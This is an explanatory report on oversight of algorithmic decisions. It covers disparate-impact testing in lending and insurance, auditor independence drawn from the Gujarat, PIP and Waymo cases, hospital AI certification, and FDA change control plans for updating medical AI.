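For almost fifty years, federal regulators accepted both kinds of claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact, and the OCC dropped it from bank examinations that July. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Act, effective July 21, 2026. According to KPMG (2026), the agency concluded that the phrase "on the basis of" in the Act does not refer to the effects of an action. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. In August the Federal Trade Commission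 also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026).

Federal credit regulation now covers disparate treatment but not disparate impact. Congress has not changed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of it. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB on October 29, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Lenders must also comply with state laws and, for home loans, the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 covers disparate impact.

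### The adverse impact ratio

Suppose the bank with the new personal-loan model receives applications from 6,000 white and 1,500 Black people. It approves 3,600 of the white applicants (60%) and 660 of the Black applicants (44%). The adverse impact ratio divides the second rate by the first:

(660 / 1,500) ÷ (3,600 / 6,000) = 0.44 ÷ 0.60 = 0.73

Under the four-fifths convention, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The bank would have needed to approve 720 Black applicants, 60 more than it did, to reach 0.8. The convention comes from 1978 federal hiring guidelines, and Regulation B does not set it as a pass mark for lenders.

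Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 16 percentage points. If the model were equally likely to approve people in both groups, samples of this size would seldom show a gap of more than three points. But the ratio can miss a large difference when a lender approves most people. Approval rates of 95% and 80% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes, even though the second group is refused four times as often. The ratio also does not account for prices. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with two advocacy groups, found disparities in the interest rates that some groups paid.

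A low ratio doesn't show why the groups differ. Black applicants might have lower incomes or shorter credit records on average, and a model that uses those inputs would refuse them more often even if it had no information about race. The bank would then have to show that the inputs help predict default, and ask whether a different model would predict almost as well with a smaller gap between the groups.

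### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A less discriminatory model that is about as accurate often exists, because machine-learning models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many individual applicants. To find one, developers first look for inputs that add a lot to the gap in outcomes between groups but little to accuracy. They retrain the model without those inputs, try other settings, or add a penalty for unequal outcomes during training. Then they compare all the versions on the same set of loans and applications held back from training.

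In this invented example, the bank keeps total approvals at 4,260, so that a version cannot improve its ratio simply by approving more people. The bank's existing pass mark for ranking borrowers is an AUC of at least 0.75:

| Version | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.770 | 3,600 | 660 | 0.73 |
| One input removed | 0.768 | 3,560 | 700 | 0.79 |
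| Input removed, settings changed | 0.765 | 3,530 | 730 | 0.83 |
| Strong penalty for unequal outcomes | 0.742 | 3,450 | 810 | 0.94 |

The last version fails the bank's accuracy test, but the third passes and approves 70 more Black applicants than the original. If the third version also raised the default rate among approved borrowers from 5% to 5.1%, the bank would have about four more defaults, costing about $26,000 at $6,000 each. No federal rule specifies how much accuracy a lender should give up, so the bank has to set its own limit, preferably before the search.

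The third version's ratio is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.78 to 0.87, which includes values below four-fifths. If developers try 200 versions and keep the best, some of its advantage will be due to luck, so they should test it again on new applicants.

The search also creates a legal risk. The bank approves 70 fewer white applicants under the third version, and one of those rejected might argue that the bank chose it because of race. Lenders could once answer that they were reducing their exposure to disparate-impact claims, but that answer is weaker now that the CFPB has removed such claims from Regulation B.

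### Estimating race from names and addresses

The bank would not normally have the counts in this example. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, with an exception for mortgages, where federal law requires them to collect it. For other loans, analysts usually estimate race from surname and address, using census data:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

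Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that a Black person is twice as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. An analyst who assigns everyone to their more likely group would label the applicant Black, and would be wrong for 43% of people with the same surname and area.

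These errors affect the ratio. Suppose a quarter of the applicants labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the measured approval rates become:

- labelled Black: 0.75 × 44% + 0.25 × 60% = 48%
- labelled white: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 44% = 59.2%

The ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.81, and the bank appears to pass. But Black applicants in mostly white areas are more likely to be labelled white. If they also have higher incomes, the people still labelled Black will be poorer than Black applicants as a whole, and the test will tend to exaggerate the gap instead. Analysts can use the probabilities as weights rather than assigning each person to one group, but these weights still rely on the same estimates.

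Even perfect data on race would cover only people who applied, so a lender that advertises only in white neighbourhoods could still have an excellent ratio. The CFPB's new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer says that ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities.

### What a refused applicant must be told

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, either in the notice or on request. This protection does not depend on group statistics. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the main reasons, such as card balances close to the limit or a short credit history. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low or that they did not meet its internal standards.

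A lender cannot accurately explain a refusal unless it knows which inputs pushed the applicant over the cut-off. For a model built from several hundred decision trees, engineers can replace one input at a time with a reference value and run the model again. Suppose the model estimates a 12% risk of default and the lender's cut-off is 8%. Reducing the applicant's card balances from 90% of the limit to 30% lowers the estimate to 7%, while lengthening the credit history from one year to ten lowers it to 9%. High balances are therefore the main reason. Using a 20-year credit history as the reference value might make the short history the main reason instead, so the lender also has to justify its reference values.

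The duty therefore discourages the use of opaque models, because a lender that cannot explain a model's refusals has a legal reason not to use it, even if the model predicts defaults very well. The duty also applies when a language model recommends the refusal. Prompting the model for an explanation is not enough, because a convincing explanation may not match what produced the recommendation.

Notices that give the reasons for a decision are much less useful for finding discrimination, because an accurate reason can still refer to an input that puts one group at a disadvantage.

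### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices. In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact and had no adequate policies for finding it. The office treats these failures as unfair or deceptive conduct, separate from any unequal outcome. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

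Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, so applicants could get a worse score because of where they had studied. The state alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. The model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, so a reviewer could have found this input without any special technique. The state also alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate the earlier lending decisions, which would carry over any unfairness in them.

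Earnest's refusal notices allegedly gave some applicants the wrong reasons. Staff had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out educational variables the models used, so when the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced none, and an employee then had to find one without knowing why the applicant had been refused.

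The settlement requires annual fair-lending tests, plus extra tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models with their test results, have methods to check the reasons on every notice, and stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank. But the settlement sets no ratio or other threshold, so Earnest must decide how large a gap requires action.

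The case also shows that states can still challenge such variables without the federal rule. Massachusetts alleged that the college variable broke the federal credit Act, which would be harder to argue today. It also alleged that using the variable was unfair under state consumer law, which the CFPB cannot repeal.

### Colorado's insurance rules

Insurers are allowed to charge riskier customers more, and unfair discrimination in insurance has traditionally meant charging different prices for the same risk. A 2021 Colorado law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), also targets outside data and models that discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability or other characteristics. Colorado planned to enforce the law with one rule on how insurers manage such models and others on how they test them, but only the rule on managing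 them is in force.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the management rule from life insurance to private car insurance and health plans in October 2025. It covers insurers that use outside data such as credit scores, shopping habits, education or social media activity. These insurers must have board oversight, an inventory of data sources and models, monitoring for drift and a process for complaints. They remain responsible for models they buy. Each year an officer must sign a statement that the company complies, or the company must submit a corrective plan. Penalties can include fines and the loss of the insurer's licence.

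The Division published a draft testing rule for life insurers in September 2023. Under Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, insurers would estimate race from first name, surname and location, then compare Hispanic, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander customers with white ones. They could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy. The test has three steps:

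| Step | Approvals | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| Is the difference statistically significant? | p-value below 0.05 | p-value below 0.05 |
| Is it large? | At least 5 percentage points | At least 5% above the average premium per $1,000 of cover |
| Does an outside variable contribute? | Its weight changes when the analyst adds race to the statistical model | Same |

An insurer can stop as soon as any answer is no. If all three are yes, the variable counts as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer must fix the problem.

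The 5-point threshold would flag some gaps that the four-fifths convention misses, and miss some that the convention flags. Approval rates of 60% and 55% differ by 5 points, which reaches the threshold, but their ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths cutoff of 0.8. Rates of 20% and 15.5% fall below that cutoff, with a ratio of 0.78, but differ by only 4.5 points.

The first step works poorly for small insurers. The American Academy of Actuaries warned Colorado that p-values tend to shrink as samples grow and may be unreliable in small ones. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference between approval rates of 90% and 82% would not be statistically significant, so the insurer could stop testing without considering whether an eight-point gap is too large. The third step, read literally, would fail almost every outside variable that reached it. A variable's weight nearly always changes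 slightly when an analyst adds another variable, and the draft sets no minimum change.

None of these thresholds is final. In 2024 the life insurers' trade association proposed its own draft, on which the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) also commented. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that as of June 10, 2026, the Division had not adopted testing rules for any of the three kinds of insurance. Until it does, insurers can leave the description of their testing out of their annual reports. The lack of testing rules also weakens the management rule, because its framework for correcting unfair discrimination refers to problems found through tests the Division has not yet adopted.

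### The insurance commissioners' bulletin and pilot

Most other states have no comparable rule. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, issued a model bulletin that asks insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI. The bulletin applies only in states that adopt it. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had done so, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

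The NAIC developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help examiners check such programmes. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists its four sets of questions, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs AI, its high-risk systems and the data behind its models. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Colorado, began a pilot in March 2026 that was due to run through September. Some states used the questions in scheduled examinations and others sent them as a separate questionnaire, so their results may be hard to compare.

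PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the NAIC renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in August to reduce confusion about its purpose. It is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Regulators planned two more rounds of public comment before considering a final version at their autumn meeting. Scott Kosnoff, an insurance lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, thinks regulators mostly want to "get smart" about how insurers use AI. Examiners can use the questions to find out whether an insurer has ever tested a pricing model for discrimination, but they have no common threshold for deciding whether a gap found in testing is too large.

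## Choosing who does the checking

When examiners ask an insurer how it tests its models, the insurer mostly describes work by its own employees or by outsiders it has hired. Much of the evidence about medical software and automated vehicles also comes from people the maker pays. Whoever chooses and pays a checker can influence what the checker examines and how frankly they report what they find.

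### The checkers in use

| Checker | Who chooses and pays | Access | What the public sees | Liability for a poor check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government reviewer, such as FDA | The law assigns the reviewer; the maker usually pays a set fee | Whatever the law lets the agency demand | A summary of the decision | Usually little; US law shields most regulatory judgements from lawsuits |
| Notified body for medical devices | The maker | Technical files, quality system and premises | The certificate, rarely the full reasons | Depends on national courts |
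| Technical service, a laboratory that tests vehicles for an approval authority | The maker, usually from laboratories the authority has designated | Design documents and test vehicles | The authority's approval | Depends on national law |
| Hired outside auditor | The client, which also sets the scope | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the client releases | Mostly to the client, under the contract |
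| Internal reviewer | The employer | Potentially everything | Usually nothing | The employer answers for the product |
| Customer, such as a hospital | The customer | What the supplier agrees to share, plus the customer's own tests | Usually nothing | The customer may answer for how it used the product |

FDA has no clients to lose, because a maker pays the same fee whether its application succeeds or fails, but a notified body does. EU law limits shopping around by barring a maker from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, but the maker can still start with the one reputed to be easiest.

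Independent auditors often have less access. Kim and colleagues note that outside auditors may lack critical data, while internal ones may have conflicts of interest. Banks try to avoid this trade-off through effective challenge, which gives internal critics enough standing to change a model.

Hospitals have a strong interest in whether a product works, but they depend on the supplier for information. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, and the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI, suggests that before buying a tool, hospitals ask how the supplier tested it, how the supplier looked for bias, and whether the supplier will validate it on a sample that resembles local patients. The guidance also advises hospitals to reserve a right to audit suppliers' use of data, but that right would not let a hospital inspect the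 model.

A local test is also likely to be small. If a clinic tries a screening tool on 200 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, and the tool detects 17 of those 20, its measured sensitivity is 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%, so a test this size could identify a very poor tool but not a mediocre one.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much payment affects audits comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state regulator.

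The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

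The study covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

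Repeating only one reading in five still deters auditors from falsifying readings. If the engineers choose each reading independently, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) that they will repeat at least one of ten falsified readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, while only 19% of the repeat measurements fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and the new arrangement cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more violations when the plant was not paying them, so the false reports were not just the work of a few dishonest firms.

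About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to how the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limits. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mostly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

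The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but notified bodies and hired auditors of AI have the same conflict of interest as the auditors they studied. Rechecking would also work wherever someone can repeat the original test cheaply. A second laboratory could rerun retinal software on stored images with known answers, or recalculate a lender's approval rates from the same applications. In the EU, the national authorities that oversee notified bodies already review a sample of their assessments, but they reread the files rather than retest the product.

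Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where about 40 audit firms made the same standard measurements, because few firms are equipped to examine a robotaxi's driving software. The researchers raised money for the central fund in Gujarat, but a permanent scheme would need public money or a levy on developers.

The biggest difference is that smoke has a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant's owner had to write down a false number. An AI auditor can report every number honestly and still please the client by accepting a narrow question, easy test cases or a generous threshold. Repeating the measurements would not reveal these choices.

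AI auditing has few standard methods, though more would help. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond an AI model to the system around it. About two thirds proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Of the 58 documents, 20 concerned healthcare, but only three concerned transport and three finance.

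### The PIP breast implants

An honest checker can still fail if the maker lies about its product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). PIP used industrial-grade silicone instead of the approved gel. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) reports that more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010.

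TÜV Rheinland had inspected PIP's premises several times, always with advance notice. In 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland could have noticed this without analysing the gel. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered payments of €3,000 each in a case covering more than 13,000 women.

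Courts disagreed for years about who was liable. At first, a French commercial court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts rejected such claims (National Law Review, *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). In 2015 the Aix appeal court found no fault in another case. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, and it left liability to national law (Mezher 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*).

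The press release from the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) describes that year's judgment as the first in which an appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned part of the judgment in *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023). But according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, it confirmed the central point, that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. This ruling came 13 years after the implants were withdrawn, so the threat of liability is a slow way to keep certifiers careful.

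After the scandal, the EU required unannounced audits of device makers. The current reform of device law would largely abolish them, according to *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies. The association's members earn money from these audits, but the PIP case supports its objection, because a dishonest maker can prepare for a visit it expects.

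A software maker could submit one version for certification and run another on its servers, and neither the hospital nor the notified body would see the difference. A reviewer can guard against this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the certified software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In an unannounced check, an inspector can then compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the version in use.

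### Waymo's outside audits

Waymo has voluntarily submitted three of its programmes to TÜV SÜD, a testing company separate from TÜV Rheinland. Most of the criteria came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE International.

| Programme | What TÜV SÜD examined | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Work with police and fire services (2024) | The programme, plus closed-course tests of how the car responds to officers' instructions and crash scenes | AVSC guideline on first responders |
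| Safety case (2025) | Policy documents, staff interviews and checks that staff follow the policies | AVSC best practice on assessing safety cases; ISO 15026-2 |
| Remote assistance (2025) | Training and daily practice, including a site visit of several days | AVSC best practice on remote assistance |

The company's announcements, Waymo (2024) and Waymo (2025), report that all three programmes met their criteria. Neither gives a numerical pass mark or mentions any weakness the auditor found. TÜV SÜD compared Waymo's practice with lists of recommendations and requirements, so passing meant conforming to those documents rather than reaching a given level of safety.

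Conformity to a standard can be poor evidence of safety. ISO 15026-2 specifies what a safety case must contain and how to structure it, but not how good those contents must be, so a developer could satisfy it with a well-organised argument based on weak evidence. The 2025 audit therefore supports the claim that Waymo has a proper procedure for building its safety case, but does not show whether the cars are safe enough. Waymo's twelve release criteria address that question more directly, but the 2025 announcement does not say that TÜV SÜD checked any release against them. An audit with this scope could easily miss a fault like the failures to stop for school buses.

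Waymo may also have influenced the criteria. Francesca Favarò, who leads its work on safety best practices, said in the 2024 announcement that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices". That is to be expected in a young industry where developers have most of the expertise, but it makes a perfect result less impressive.

Unlike Waymo's own papers, the audits still provide some evidence from outside the company that Waymo follows its written procedures, because the auditors interviewed staff and watched remote operators at work. The 2024 tests also covered how the car behaves, though only in a few staged situations.

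### Certifying hospitals instead of software

In medicine, the main voluntary scheme checks the organisations that use AI. Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) that is intended to spread common practices to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations. The partners published their guidance that September, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the certificate's five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The certificate does not validate individual products.

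The guidance sets no minimum accuracy for any tool. CHAI has also published playbooks with baseline controls, but each organisation is meant to interpret these in its own context (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). The Joint Commission wants the certificate to suit both major health systems and small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). This flexibility makes the scheme practical for small providers, but one certified hospital may have tested the same software far less rigorously than another.

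Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the group's inventory and asked for the supplier's contract, the data used to evaluate the tool and the group's risk assessment. The assessor then asked staff, including an emergency nurse, how they used the tool. The nurse treats its output as one more data point, like a blood count.

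Because the assessor chose the tool, the hospital could not present only its best example. But the method depends on a complete inventory, and Klein does not mention any retesting of the software. A hospital might pass with a tool that works poorly on its patients if the hospital's evaluation looked thorough on paper.

The Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation matters to hospitals because Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, accepts it as evidence that they meet the conditions for payment. But a hospital that fails the AI certification loses only the certification itself, and can keep using the same tools.

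Other bodies have started similar schemes. URAC, another accreditor, gave its first AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). The American College of Radiology launched a programme for radiology facilities in December and will begin with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). This programme too evaluates governance, deployment and monitoring.

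### How to read an audit claim

A reader can test any claim that someone has audited an AI system by asking six questions:

| Test | Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which product, version and use did the auditor examine? | The audit covered procedures, but the advertisement promises safety |
| Criteria | What counted as a pass, and who decided that in advance? | There was no threshold, or the client wrote it |
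| Access | Could the auditor choose the cases and see the raw results? | The client selected the examples |
| Independence | Who chose and paid the auditor? | The auditor hopes for more work from the client |
| Publication | Can outsiders read the findings, including the bad ones? | Only a press release is available |
| Consequence | What would have happened after a failure? | The client could have stayed silent |

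Davis and colleagues explain that aerospace auditors require evidence from the same level as the claim, so a claim about a whole system needs tests of the whole system. By that rule, a claim that AI makes a hospital safer needs evidence about the hospital's patients, and minutes from its AI committee would not be enough.

Suppose a lender announces that an independent audit found its credit model fair. The audit may have covered approvals but not interest rates. If the auditor used the four-fifths convention, the model could pass despite a large gap in refusal rates. The auditor may also have relied on the lender's own estimates of applicants' race.

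The lender could even have hired several auditors and published only the favourable report. Each extra audit gives an unfair model another chance to pass by luck, so a reader should also ask whether the lender commissioned any audits it did not publish.

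## Approving changes after release

An approval covers the version that someone tested. Software makers then fix bugs, retrain models on new data and add support for new equipment, and any of these changes can make the old test results misleading. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. Makers will put off improvements if a regulator demands a full application for every change, but if it demands nothing, an approved product can gradually become one that no outsider has examined.

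Makers of medical AI mostly freeze their models, which avoids the need to approve changes. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, describes products on the market as generally locked. But a frozen model can still perform worse over time, because hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients.

### What a change control plan contains

US law generally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which FDA authorises together with the device. Covington dates the first such plans to as early as 2020. A plan sets a pass mark for future versions of the software, and the maker can release a version that meets it without asking FDA again.

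FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts. The table applies them to one of the agency's examples, software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue:

| Part | Contents | Feeding-tube software |
|---|---|---|
| List of changes | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | Retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes; support more X-ray machines |
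| Test protocol | How the maker will gather data, retrain, test and release, with acceptance criteria | Sensitivity must reach a stated target; results on new machines must match those on old ones |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined | Whether training on images from new machines harms results on old ones |

The list limits what the maker may do. If the maker also trained the software to spot a collapsed lung, it would need a new application before offering that feature, however accurate the feature was. FDA recommends a short list of specific changes, all within the device's existing intended use. It will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go.

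Under the protocol, the maker keeps test data separate from training data and compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparison with the original prevents small losses in performance from adding up, as they can along a chain of predicates. Similarly, a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, unless FDA has since cleared the updated version in a new application.

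If a new version misses an acceptance criterion, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted files. This exception is reasonable, but the maker itself decides whether it applies. A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling the device illegally, and FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

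### How Fibresolve's second version passed

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Some of its authors work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

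The original version used only the scan. The developers trained a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out), and combined its output with that of the original. If the age, sex or forced vital capacity is missing, the software uses the original version.

The new version had to show sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and neither could be more than ten percentage points worse than before. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease:

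| | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 (95% interval) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% (34.4–55.3%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% (83.0–91.7%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met every limit. It found three more of the 83 patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms among the other 217, differences small enough to be due to chance. The plan required only evidence that the update had not made the software much worse.

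Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose patients who might otherwise need a biopsy, and one common type of lung biopsy gives a diagnosis only about 36% of the time. A 30% floor is therefore easier to justify for Fibresolve than for a screening test, where it would be far too low. The floor was also stricter than it looks, because software tested on 83 patients has to find about 33 of them to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 found 34, so a new version that found two fewer would have failed, even though it would have been well within the ten-point margin.

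The limits applied to the whole group, and an overall result can hide weaker results in a subgroup. For the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind of image Fibresolve is meant to use, specificity was 84.5%. The lower end of the interval was 76.0%, so that subgroup alone would not have established specificity above 80%. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the extra information did not help with early disease.

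The 300 patients were also in the study behind the original authorisation. Using them again allowed a direct comparison between versions but carries the same risk as the reuse of IDx-DR's trial data. If the company keeps testing new versions on the same scans, it may choose the one that happens to suit those patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not an independent validation. A plan could address this by requiring new patients after a certain number of updates.

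### Why so few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked for plans among the AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found them for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers checked what the public documents reported about each plan:

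| Element | Share of the 43 plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Test protocol | 83% |
| How users will learn of changes | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Of the plans that specified how users would learn of changes, 70% used new labelling or instructions and only 30% included contacting users directly. A radiologist who has used a program for two years is unlikely to reread its manual and could easily miss a change in how often it raises false alarms.

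Dabek and colleagues attribute the low use to "unidentified barriers". Timing probably explains part of it, because FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024, and companies prepare applications long before they receive a decision. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025. Plans were still rare that year, when FDA authorised 331 AI devices, most of them for radiology.

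The plans also offer some makers little benefit. Staff stressed in FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the plans are optional. A maker has to do much of the work before it knows which changes it will want. If it later makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it needs a new application anyway, and FDA has to authorise the plan again for the modified device. A company that expects to redesign its product in two years might reasonably skip the plan. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggests that companies may be waiting for evidence that plans save time. The industry group AdvaMed also considers FDA's guidance inconsistent with the law that created the plans, according to BioWorld.

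European makers have even more reason to leave their models unchanged, because an update can trigger a new conformity assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead them to sell a static model. The proposed reform would add change control plans to EU device law. The AI Act already exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker defined them at the initial one, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

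### Over-the-air updates to vehicles

A carmaker can update the software in thousands of vehicles overnight through the mobile network. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs such updates in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. An approval authority audits the manufacturer's procedures for recording software versions, identifying the affected vehicles and judging the effects of each update. It then issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

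With those procedures in place, the manufacturer decides which of its updates need the authority's review. If an update affects a system covered by the type approval, such as automated lane keeping, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for new tests. If the update changes only the music player, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and sends the update. The regulation also requires that the car be able to reject a tampered update and that it return to the previous version or go into a safe state if installation fails.

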